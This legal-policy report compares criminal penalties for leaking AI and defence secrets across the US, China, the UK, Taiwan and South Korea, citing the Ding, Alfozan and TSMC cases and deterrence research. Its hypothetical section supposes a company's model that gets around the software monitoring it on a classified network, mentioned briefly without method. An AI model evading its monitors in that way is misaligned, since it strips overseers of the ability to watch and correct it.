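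The charge against Brinksman carries up to ten years in prison for each count. It remains an allegation, as the Justice Department acknowledged in a statement carried by Townhall's *FBI Arrests Government Contractor Over Alleged Leaks of Classified Defense Information* (2026). When the department arrested him, it had announced no charge against the newsletter's publisher, who had written that the public deserved to know what was in the CIA assessments she reported on. That belief would not give Brinksman a defence, even if he shared it. Frese, who faced similar accusations in 2019, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to two and a half years.

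### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

The best-known criminal case over AI secrets concerns commercial information. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and gained access to designs for its AI supercomputers. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account. At his trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages of this material, including details of Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

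The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced four counts of trade secret theft against a former Google engineer in March 2024. A new indictment in February 2025 added economic espionage, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of each offence, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The maximum sentences added up to 175 years.

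While working for Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. His lawyers said he had only prepared to start a company, as many engineers in Silicon Valley do, and had copied notes to help him remember his work. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone.

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his conclusion that the evidence could not prove that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding "knew or intended" that his actions would benefit China's government. Some of the best evidence against Ding came later. He applied to a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, months after the uploads ended. The application might suggest that he already wanted to help the government when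 he copied the files, but he could also have copied them for his own career and looked for state support afterwards.

Chhabria left the trade-secret convictions in place, although he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Atkins (2026) reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* that prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement.

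On 1 September, Linwei Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that the sentencing guidelines had recommended zero to six months, which the judge thought too little for a "systematic" and "brazen" theft. Ding must also pay almost $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

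The recommended range was probably so low because the guidelines for trade-secret theft depend heavily on the financial loss that prosecutors can prove. A company may value its designs at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the loss may be hard to prove if nobody used the stolen copy. Economic espionage can bring a much longer sentence. Dongfan Chung, the engineer convicted of spying for China, received more than 15 years.

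Other trade-secret thieves have received far less than ten years. Anthony Levandowski took files about self-driving cars from Google and later led Uber's rival project. The US Department of Justice reported in 2020 that his judge called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen" but sentenced him to 18 months. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Chenguang Gong received nearly four years for stealing military-related sensor technology. According to the department, prosecutors accused him of a long pattern of stealing from US companies to benefit China's armed forces.

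Ding's punishment may not be over. In October 2026 the government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The FBI had called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, but the economic espionage part of the verdict stood for less than seven months.

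### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

Prosecutors have so far charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, with an offence that is much easier to prove. On 30 September 2026, staff found an encrypted audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates and that he had no authority to attend meetings there.

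The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. According to ANI, he faces one charge of intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. For this charge, prosecutors do not have to prove that the conversations contained trade secrets or that he wanted to help a foreign state.

Officials nevertheless presented the case as a threat to the nation from the start. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, mentioned "foreign threats" when the department announced the charge. Prosecutors later alleged that Alfozan had often been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported that he had a one-way flight to Riyadh booked for three days after his arrest. His lawyers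 replied that he was about to have an interview for US citizenship.

On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered the Saudi engineer held without bail because he might flee. In their filing for that hearing, prosecutors warned of possible "additional serious charges", according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. But in November they told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

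Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The trade-secret material could support a further charge, but many engineers have such material on their computers for legitimate reasons. Prosecutors would have to prove that Alfozan had stolen it and meant it to benefit someone other than OpenAI.

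Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay. No court has yet decided whether he planted the device, why he might have done so or whether anyone else received the recordings. OpenAI has said it found no sign of improper access to model weights or source code, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

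The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force while Alfozan was in jail. Two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead it and report to Attorney General Todd Blanche. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its targets as foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud. The list does not include employees who warn the press about a dangerous model. The task force can make prosecutions more likely by combining the work of different offices, but it cannot create new offences or raise maximum penalties.

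### What the engineer could face

A hypothetical engineer with a Top Secret clearance has found that her company's model gets around the software meant to monitor it on a classified network. The criminal penalties she could face depend on what she discloses and to whom.

| Material | To a reporter | To a rival company | To a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command records from the classified network | Section 793, up to 10 years | Section 793, up to 10 years | Section 794, up to life |
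| The model's unclassified weights | Possibly none of the offences listed earlier | Section 1832, up to 10 years | Section 1831, up to 15 years, and up to 20 under export-control law if it covers the weights |
| A spoken account of how the model avoids the monitor | Possibly section 793, up to 10 years | Section 1832 and possibly section 793, up to 10 years each | Section 1831, up to 15 years, or possibly section 794, up to life |

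The classified records are the clearest case. The engineer would commit the same section 793 offence whether she gave them to a reporter or a rival, even if she only wanted to warn the public. Giving them to the rival would be an offence even if its staff held clearances, because they would not need her records for their work. She could also face up to five years in prison under section 1924 if she knowingly took the records home to keep there, even if she never showed them to anyone. Prosecutors could also use section 798 if the records described how the agency intercepts foreign communications.

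Motive matters more for leaks of model weights, because a trade-secret prosecution requires an intention to benefit someone economically. An insider who gave a copy to a reporter so that independent experts could test it might not have that intention. A prosecutor could argue that the newspaper would profit from the story, but would still have to show that the insider intended this. The insider's company could sue in either case.

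If the rival was secretly working for a foreign government and she learned this only after handing over the weights, she could defend herself against an economic espionage charge with the argument that succeeded for Ding. She would still face up to ten years in prison for the theft.

Her spoken account is the hardest to assess. If she describes the fault in general terms, without mentioning the agency or its tasks, she may reveal only a trade secret. But the government could argue that any weakness in a system on its classified network relates to the national defense. It would then have to prove that she had reason to believe her words could cause harm, and it might use her own warning that the fault was dangerous as evidence.

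She could disclose even less, telling the reporter only that her managers are hiding a fault from a customer. That might breach only her employment contract. But if the contract with the agency is classified, even naming the customer could be a crime.

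## Penalties in China, the United Kingdom, Taiwan and South Korea

Under US law, an engineer who takes a company's unclassified training method abroad may commit only a trade-secret offence. In Taiwan or South Korea, the same act could be a security offence if the government had put that kind of technology on a protected list. China and the United Kingdom distinguish more sharply between state secrets and commercial secrets, though both now punish the theft of commercial secrets more severely when they are meant for foreigners.

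### China's state secrets and "work secrets"

China revised its main secrecy statute, the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), in February 2024. It defines state secrets as matters affecting national security and interests that officials have designated through legal procedures and only a limited group may know for a set time. The subjects it lists include science and technology, as well as economic and social development. It sets three levels of secrecy according to the harm a leak would cause. Secrecy normally lasts no more than 30 years at the highest level, 20 at the middle one and 10 at the lowest, according to the Chinese text published by NPC Observer (2024), a site that follows Chinese legislation.

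Unlike the US classification order, China's list of subjects that can be classified does not require the government to own or control the information, so a private company's AI research could become a state secret if an authorised body designated it.

Every citizen and organisation has a duty to keep state secrets. In practice, the revision mainly affects government agencies and enterprises with access to secrets, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*. But Ross (2024) warns in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the law's ambiguity leaves prosecutors wide discretion. If investigators are unsure whether leaked information was a state secret, national or provincial secrecy officials decide, so an engineer who leaks an unmarked file might learn whether it was secret only after her arrest.

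The revision also added "work secrets", meaning information that agencies produce or obtain in their work that is not a state secret but would have some adverse effect if leaked. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* notes that the law does not clearly define the category. An unflattering official test of a Chinese AI model could easily fit it. However, Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the rule mainly targets government staff. The law's article on work secrets sets no penalty and leaves the details to later rules, so it is a weak basis for predicting what would happen to a company engineer.

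Under China's Criminal Law, the penalty for leaking state secrets depends heavily on who receives them. Leaking them within China carries up to seven years in prison. Supplying them to any foreign organisation or individual, not just a government, usually carries five to ten years, but the sentence can rise to life in especially serious cases, or to death if the harm to the country is exceptionally grave. The offence of supplying secrets to foreign recipients also covers "intelligence", which China's Supreme People's Court interpreted in 2001 as including unpublished matters that affect national security. Under the same interpretation, a missing secrecy mark is no defence for someone who should have known what the material was.

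Chinese state television reported in 2016 that Huang Yu, a computer technician who had worked at a cryptography institute, had been sentenced to death for selling about 150,000 classified documents to a foreign spy agency.

Neither the secrecy law nor the Criminal Law lets a defendant argue that a leak served the public. In 2015 a Beijing court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu to seven years in prison for sending a Communist Party document to a Chinese-language publisher abroad. The document warned officials against ideas such as press freedom. An appeal court cut the term to five years, and the authorities let her serve it at home because of her health. Her case suggests that a Chinese engineer who warned a foreign newspaper about a dangerous state AI project would face the more serious charge of giving secrets to a foreign recipient, even if no foreign government was involved.

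In China, ordinary trade secret offences carry up to ten years in prison. Since 2021, a separate offence of stealing or supplying trade secrets for foreign recipients has carried a maximum of 15 years.

### Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers

China also tries to prevent leaks of AI secrets by controlling the movements of the people who know them. Under the secrecy law, staff in posts with access to state secrets need approval to go abroad. After they leave those posts, the state restricts their travel and choice of job for a period. The 2024 revision of the law provides for compensation when secrecy rules limit their rights.

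In May 2026 a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, reported that officials had begun to require leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval for foreign trips. Previously, some private-sector engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission. Officials were choosing people by their importance to the country, so the rule could apply to a junior researcher with a valuable skill but not to her manager.

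By late September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Both stories rely on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to either. The number of people on the list is not publicly known.

A separate, public set of rules has been in force since 15 September 2026. Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), shows that officials may stop a citizen from leaving the country for breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no limit on the length of this ban, though it limits bans for some other violations to between six months and three years. Officials must explain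 the ban in writing and tell the person how to challenge it, unless doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

宋 and 管 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation creates no general requirement to get approval before leaving. That seems to fit the text, which deals with people who have broken a rule. The reported approval list, however, applies to people whom nobody has accused of anything.

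### The United Kingdom's two secrecy laws

British law separates leaking from helping a foreign power more sharply than US law does. Leaks carry up to two years in prison under the Official Secrets Act 1989, while disclosures linked to a foreign power carry up to life under the National Security Act 2023.

The 1989 Act protects information about security and intelligence, defence, international relations and the investigation of crime. It mainly binds Crown servants (ministers, civil servants, police and the armed forces) and government contractors, which would include an AI engineer whose company supplies the Ministry of Defence. For most of them, prosecutors must prove that the disclosure was damaging. Members of the intelligence services, and others whom a minister has formally notified, commit an offence by disclosing anything about their security or intelligence work, even if the disclosure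 does no harm. Journalists and others who receive protected information can commit an offence by passing it on, but only if doing so is damaging and they know, or have good reason to believe, that it would be.

The Act could apply to AI safety work unrelated to spying, because it covers official information whose release would be likely to result in a crime. A civil servant who tested a private company's model could fall under that rule if they published a working method for making it write malicious software, but probably not if they revealed only that the model had failed a test.

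Parliament designed the 1989 Act to exclude a public-interest defence. In 1985 a jury had acquitted Clive Ponting, a defence official who sent a member of Parliament documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship in the Falklands War. The 1989 Act left out the words Ponting had relied on in the old law, which allowed an official to disclose information to someone if it was his duty "in the interest of the State" to do so.

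David Shayler, who had worked for MI5, the domestic security service, gave documents to the Mail on Sunday in 1997, saying he wanted to expose wrongdoing and incompetence. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that he could not argue that his disclosures were in the public interest. The court also considered whether such a strict ban was compatible with the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights.

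The judges upheld the ban because it was not absolute. Shayler could have taken his concerns to a staff counsellor, the police, the Attorney General or a minister. He could also have asked for permission to publish and, if his superiors refused, asked a court to review the refusal. How convincing the ruling is therefore depends on how useful those routes are. An officer might reasonably doubt that the managers she was accusing would give her permission, and few officers would go to court against their own service. A jury convicted Shayler later that year, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison.

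The Lords left open whether a leaker could claim necessity, a narrow defence for people who break the law to prevent imminent death or serious injury. Katharine Gun, a translator at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, planned to use it. She had leaked a US request for help in spying on United Nations delegates before the Iraq war. Prosecutors dropped her case in 2004, so no court ruled on her defence.

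The most serious offence under the 2023 Act is obtaining or disclosing protected information for a purpose that the person knows, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. Information is protected if access to it is restricted to protect those interests, or if one would reasonably expect it to be, so it needs no formal marking. Prosecutors must also prove that the person was acting on behalf of a foreign power or intended to benefit one.

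A second offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, covers trade secrets. Prosecutors must prove the same foreign link but not a prejudicial purpose. The information must have industrial, economic or military value that would fall if it became generally known. An AI company's weights and unpublished methods should qualify easily.

The Act makes no exception for allies. An engineer in London who sent her company's technical file to a US government agency, hoping it would act on a dangerous fault, might be intending to benefit a foreign power. A prosecution seems unlikely, but a cautious lawyer would tell her not to send the file. If she gave the same file to a British newspaper, there would normally be no link to a foreign power, and her employer would have to rely on a civil claim or dismissal.

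### Taiwan and the TSMC case

Taiwan punishes leaks of classified government information under one law and protects certain company secrets under another. In 2022 its legislature amended the National Security Act to create a category called national core key technologies, whose loss would seriously damage national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. The government's first list of these technologies, published in December 2023, had 22 entries, including methods of making chips at 14 nanometres or below.

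The information must also be a trade secret, so a technique already in textbooks does not count. Anyone can commit the offence. Taking or disclosing such a secret for a foreign country, China or a hostile force is punishable by five to twelve years in prison. The term is three to ten years if the person intends the secret to be used outside Taiwan. The Act has no public-interest defence. A whistleblower law in force since July 2025 covers public bodies and state-controlled enterprises, but not ordinary private companies.

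The best-known prosecution concerns Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chip-manufacturing machines. According to Courthouse News, the judge found that he used his friendships with former colleagues to collect secrets about TSMC's new 2-nanometre process, which he photographed and copied. Prosecutors believed he wanted to improve his new employer's machines so that TSMC would buy more of them.

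Taiwan arrested six people in August 2025 over a technology leak. Tokyo Electron dismissed an employee and cooperated with investigators, Fortune (2025) reported. Prosecutors sought 14 years in prison for Chen, a former TSMC engineer, on charges that included offences under the National Security Act. The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced him to ten years in April 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). Prosecutors had also charged the Tokyo Electron subsidiary, since a company can be liable for failing to prevent an employee's offence.

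On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected appeals by Chen and another former TSMC employee, who had been sentenced to six years. The ruling made their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). An appeal by another defendant, Lu Yi-yin, was still pending.

Groups with ties to China regularly target Taiwan's companies, and this was a large part of the argument for the law. But Chen's new employer came from a friendly country and was one of TSMC's own suppliers. The case shows that a security offence can extend to such recipients when it depends on the technology rather than on who receives it.

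### South Korea's national core technologies

South Korea has used this model for longer. Its 2006 industrial technology protection law lets the industry ministry designate national core technologies, meaning those whose loss abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. The list has more than 70 entries, in fields such as chips, displays, ships and nuclear power. One reason for a separate law was that the criminal code's espionage offence long applied only to spying for an enemy state, which in practice meant North Korea. It did not cover an engineer who sold chip designs to a Chinese company.

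In South Korea, leaking a core technology abroad carries at least three years in prison. The law sets no upper limit, so the general maximum of 30 years for a fixed sentence applies. In July 2025 the latest amendments raised the maximum fine to 6.5 billion won (roughly $4.5 million) and made convictions easier. Prosecutors previously had to prove that the defendant's purpose was to have the technology used abroad, but now they only have to prove that the defendant knew it would be. Leaks of other protected industrial technology carry up to 15 years if the technology goes abroad and up to ten if it stays within the country.

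Actual sentences are much lower. A Chinese engineer at the memory-chip maker SK Hynix printed thousands of pages about solving defects in chip production shortly before she left for the Chinese company Huawei in 2022. Prosecutors charged her under the industrial technology law, and in 2024 a court sentenced her to 18 months in prison and a fine of 20 million won. The Suwon High Court increased this to five years and 30 million won in 2025. After that, she could appeal only to the Supreme Court, on points of law.

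The technology law has no public-interest defence of its own. Under a general whistleblower law, a protected report does not breach a duty of confidentiality, even if it contains workplace secrets. Protection depends on what the report is about and whether it goes to a listed recipient, such as a regulator or the police, so an engineer who went straight to a newspaper could not count on it.

### How the laws compare

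| Law | What it protects | Who can commit the offence | Maximum prison term | Public-interest defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, state secrets offences | Designated secrets, and other "intelligence" supplied abroad | Anyone | 7 years for a leak at home, death for the gravest foreign cases | None |
| China, trade-secret offences | Trade secrets | Anyone | 10 years, or 15 for foreign recipients | None |
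| UK, Official Secrets Act 1989 | Official information in listed subjects | Mainly officials and contractors, and some recipients | 2 years | None |
| UK, National Security Act 2023 | Protected information and trade secrets | Anyone linked to a foreign power | Life, or 14 years for trade secrets | None |
| Taiwan, National Security Act | Trade secrets in designated technologies | Anyone | 12 years | None |
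| South Korea, industrial technology law | Designated technologies | Anyone | 30 years | None, though another law protects some reports |

Neither these countries nor the United States gives leakers a general public-interest defence, though Canada has a limited one. Britain has the widest gap between the maximum sentence for a leak to the press (two years) and the maximum for a disclosure to a foreign state (life).

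Unlike China and the United Kingdom, Taiwan and South Korea can treat company research as a security matter without anyone classifying it. The state attaches a heavier penalty to the theft of information that the company was already protecting. The engineers need no clearances, their documents carry no government markings and the company can go on selling its products.

### Should AI be on the list?

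The main argument for copying this model is that it covers private research, which US officials usually cannot classify. It would also have been easier to apply to Linwei Ding, whose economic espionage convictions failed for lack of proof that he meant to help China's government. Under a law like Taiwan's second offence, prosecutors would have needed to prove only that he intended someone to use Google's secrets abroad, and his plans for a company in China would have been strong evidence of that.

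A designated-technology law would also bring heavier penalties. Chen received ten years and Ding less than one, though the cases differ because prosecutors did not show that Ding had passed his secrets to anyone. Such a law can set a minimum term without requiring proof of financial loss, which weighs heavily in the US sentencing guidelines. None of this shows whether longer sentences would deter anyone.

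With a list, people also know in advance which fields are sensitive. That works well for chips, because an engineer knows whether she is working on a 14-nanometre process. It could work for model weights, if the government listed the weights of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A list would work much less well for algorithmic insights. A narrow entry might describe the technique it was meant to hide, and a broad one such as "efficient training methods" would cover much of the field. The list would also go out of date quickly, because many insights are valuable for only months.

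Taiwan limits this problem by requiring the information to be a trade secret as well. South Korea's Supreme Court has ruled that protected industrial technology need not meet all the conditions for a trade secret, so engineers there can be less certain about what they may discuss.

Vague categories of protected information can also suppress warnings. Families of South Korean chip workers with leukaemia and other diseases wanted official reports on the chemicals in Samsung's factories. Samsung objected that the reports contained trade secrets, and in 2018 the industry ministry agreed that parts of them contained national core technology. The next year the legislature barred public bodies from disclosing information about core technologies, with limited exceptions, and restricted the use of industrial technology information that people had obtained lawfully. Campaigners for the workers feared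 they could be punished for using such records to show that a factory was dangerous. A similar rule for AI could cover records of a model's failures because they also reveal how the company trained it.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that the offences behind China's exit bans "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). He added that outsiders would learn how China uses these powers only from actual cases.

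The other main objection is that these penalties limit researchers' freedom to change jobs and travel. Engineers take their skills with them when they change jobs, and a jury may struggle to separate those skills from a former employer's secrets. If a mistake could lead to ten years in prison instead of a lawsuit, some people will turn down lawful jobs abroad, and others may refuse to work on a listed technology at all. Governments also tend to add travel controls to the criminal penalties. Taiwan requires people who do government-funded work on core key technologies to get approval before visiting China, and the requirement can continue for three years after they leave that work. South Korean companies with certain strategic technologies can ask the government for a key employee's travel records if they fear a leak.

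Bloomberg warned that the Chinese limits might lead ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done well at bringing its AI talent home, but "it now seems these might be one way journeys". These are predictions, and the limits are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. Such effects would matter more to the United States than to most countries, because many researchers at its leading AI companies were born abroad and could work elsewhere.

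## Whether harsher penalties prevent leaks

Legislators who lengthen sentences for leaking usually expect this to deter future leaks. This assumes that insiders know the penalty, expect investigators to identify them, consider the penalty before they act, and have no motive stronger than their fear of punishment. If any of these assumptions is false, a longer sentence will prevent fewer leaks, though it may still seem just.

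### What the deterrence argument assumes

People with security clearances usually know roughly what they risk, since the nondisclosure agreement they sign lists the main criminal laws. Engineers at private AI companies may not, and one could describe a training method to a former classmate without realising that her employer considers it a trade secret. People who talk carelessly may know the law well and still not notice they are breaking it. Training or soundproof rooms might prevent some of these careless leaks, but a longer sentence for deliberate disclosure probably won't.

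Many spies know the penalty and expect to escape it. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He worked in counterintelligence and searched the bureau's case records for his name to see whether anyone suspected him. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied text from the company's files into a notes application before uploading it, and Google missed the uploads for more than a year.

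People who leak to the press may also underestimate the risk. After a news site obtained the NSA report that Reality Winner had leaked, an audit showed that six people had printed it. Only Winner had exchanged emails with the site from her work computer.

Some insiders don't seem to weigh the risk of punishment at all. Jack Teixeira's superiors in the Air National Guard warned him at least twice about his use of secret material, but he kept posting secrets to his online friends.

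Leakers' motives also vary widely. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen 2013), a study of how the US government treats leaks, repeats a list of motives that includes vanity, grudges, winning a policy argument and exposing abuse. An official who leaks to win a budget dispute might stop if he thought he would probably lose his job. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers even though he expected to spend the rest of his life in prison. Edward Snowden left the country before he let journalists name him, which suggests that the penalty affected his plans without changing his decision to leak.

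These examples are biased against deterrence, because they include only people whom the threat of punishment failed to stop. An engineer who decides against leaking because of the penalty leaves no record. The cases therefore cannot show how often penalties work.

### Certainty and severity

Economists describe the size of a threat with a simple formula:

expected penalty = probability of punishment × severity of punishment

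A 2% chance of ten years in prison and a 20% chance of one year both carry an expected penalty of 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. A person indifferent to risk would treat the two threats as equal, so a government that cannot catch more leakers could in theory compensate with longer sentences.

Few people are indifferent to risk. Someone who dislikes gambling would fear a small chance of ten years in prison more than a larger chance of a proportionally shorter sentence, but someone who thinks little about the distant future would fear it less, because the tenth year is far off.

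The formula also leaves out what people lose besides their freedom. A clearance holder who gets caught will probably lose her profession, whatever the judge decides. If she considers that as bad as five years in prison, the expected penalty is 0.3 years for a 2% chance of a ten-year sentence (2% of 15) and 1.2 years for a 20% chance of a one-year sentence (20% of six). The expected penalty is now four times as large for the more likely punishment, although its prison sentence is much shorter.

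Research on ordinary crime also suggests that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises an essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concludes that even draconian punishment deters little if people see only a slim chance of getting caught. Nagin's separate review, *Deterrence* (2013), reports that changes in police presence consistently had deterrent effects, while lengthening already long sentences had a modest effect at most. Raising the US maximum for leaks from ten years to twenty would lengthen an already long sentence. Raising Britain's two-year maximum might deter more, since two years is not a long sentence.

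This evidence applies only partly to leaks. Police can count most burglaries because the victims report them, but the owner of a secret may never learn that someone has passed it on, so nobody can count the leaks before and after a change in the law. Insiders also have more to lose than most burglars, and vetting has excluded some of the people most likely to break rules. Insiders may therefore respond to penalties more strongly than the people criminologists usually study.

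As with ordinary crime, a greater certainty of being caught probably deters leaks more than harsher penalties do, at least among insiders who weigh the risks. An agency can tell its staff that it logs every file they open, which warns them much as a visible patrol warns a thief. The size of the effect is unknown, and greater certainty of being caught would not stop someone like Snowden, who expected to be publicly identified.

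Prison also prevents crime by keeping offenders away from their targets. An agency can get most of this benefit with leakers by withdrawing their access, although they could still reveal what they remember.

### Why governments punish few leaks

For most of its history, the Espionage Act posed very little danger to people who leaked to the press. Pozen counted roughly a dozen criminal cases in the 96 years after Congress passed the Act in 1917, eight of them under President Obama. A looser definition could roughly double the total. He estimated that fewer than 0.3% of leaks led to indictments, even counting only those that intelligence agencies had referred to the Justice Department or that officials had otherwise documented in public.

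A 0.3% chance of the ten-year maximum gives an expected penalty of about 11 days in prison, and doubling the maximum would add another 11. But the 0.3% figure is an average over several decades and leakers of every rank. An analyst who prints a Top Secret report today runs a much higher risk.

Most leak cases end before trial. A Senate committee found 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986. From 2005 to 2009, agencies referred an average of 37 leaks a year to the Justice Department, which opened investigations into about 15% of them. The New York Times reported in 2013 that 153 cases over four years had produced no indictments.

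Agencies rarely imposed their own penalties either. Auditors who reviewed 68 Defense Department leak investigations from 1975 to 1982 found no sign that the department had removed anyone from a position of trust.

Leak prosecutions are rare, and the usual explanation is practical. Hundreds of people may have read the leaked document, Justice Department rules have long discouraged prosecutors from demanding journalists' records, and a trial can expose more secrets. Pozen accepts that these obstacles exist but thinks they only partly explain why prosecutions are rare, because the executive branch also benefits from leaks.

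Officials often plant stories by giving journalists secret information to promote a policy. Readers take planted stories seriously partly because some anonymous stories are real leaks. If the government stopped every real leak, readers would know that each anonymous official was speaking for the White House. Superiors also partly or tacitly approve many disclosures, so a determined investigator might trace one back to them.

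In Pozen's account, the White House controls leaks mainly through informal punishment. It may berate a suspected leaker, exclude him from meetings or push him into an obscure post, and it needs no proof to do so. This can hurt an ambitious adviser, but it doesn't work on a private soldier like Chelsea Manning, who never attended those meetings, so the government relies more on formal penalties for junior staff.

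Rahul Sagar (2013), a political theorist, replied that the same evidence supports the older explanation. He argued that people underestimate the legal and technological obstacles, and that strong public feeling restrains elected leaders. The disagreement matters for deterrence because, if Sagar is right, better monitoring should lead to many more prosecutions. Pozen predicted that prosecutions would remain rare even as technology made leakers easier to find.

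Prosecutions have since become more common. During President Trump's first term, prosecutors charged at least five insiders under the Espionage Act with disclosing secrets to the press or WikiLeaks. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026) lists three more cases in 2026, including the one against Ian Brinksman. The Reporters Committee's *Federal cases involving unauthorized disclosures to the news media* also describes a dramatic increase in punishments over time. Access logs probably explain part of the increase, as Sagar's argument would suggest. But a few cases a year is still small compared with the 55 leaks that agencies referred in the first nine months of 2020, according to The Intercept (2021), which fits Pozen's prediction.

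Obama's eight prosecutions had no obvious effect on leaking. The Intercept found that agencies made more than twice as many leak referrals in the first three years of Trump's presidency as in any other three-year period in the previous decade and a half. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because agencies choose which leaks to report and there might have been more leaks without the prosecutions. A former CIA official also pointed out that leaks about the investigation into Russian election interference were unusually frequent in those years.

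### Senior officials and junior staff

Senior officials seem to leak more than their subordinates, partly because they know more secrets and more journalists. In a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s, 42% of the current and former senior officials who replied had at least once thought it appropriate to leak to the press, though the survey did not ask specifically about classified information. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, describes leaking by White House aides and cabinet officials as rampant in all recent administrations.

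Most people whom prosecutors have charged with leaking held middle or junior posts. Stephen Kim, a Korea specialist at the State Department, received 13 months in prison in 2014 for an unauthorised disclosure. Aftergood (2014) reports in *Selective Prosecution and the Espionage Act* that Kim's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, argued at the sentencing hearing that the impunity of senior officials left the system "out of balance", though he admitted that it did not make his client innocent.

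Part of the reason is that the Justice Department usually waits for the agency that owns the secret to report a leak. Pozen found that in many agencies the report goes through the general counsel, who is often a political appointee. A general counsel is unlikely to report a leak against the wishes of the agency's head. Another reason is that junior staff tend to leak documents, which are easier to trace than conversations.

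Punishing junior staff more harshly than their superiors could strengthen or weaken deterrence. Junior staff may keep quiet because they see people like them go to prison. But they may also see their superiors leak without punishment and conclude that the rules protect careers more than national security, which would weaken their reasons for obeying.

The charges against James Comey, a former FBI director, complicate the claim that senior people escape punishment. On 5 October 2026 prosecutors accused him of two Espionage Act offences over a disclosure to the New York Times exactly ten years earlier. His lawyers say that he is innocent and that investigations in 2017 and 2019 each ended with a recommendation against charges. They have asked the court to dismiss the case, which prosecutors brought without a grand jury.

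*Espionage Act*, a newsletter from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns to reform the law, presents the case against Comey, a prominent critic of the president, as a political grudge. It adds that the FBI led many leak investigations under Comey. If other officials see the case the same way, they may become more careful about opposing the president but not about protecting secrets.

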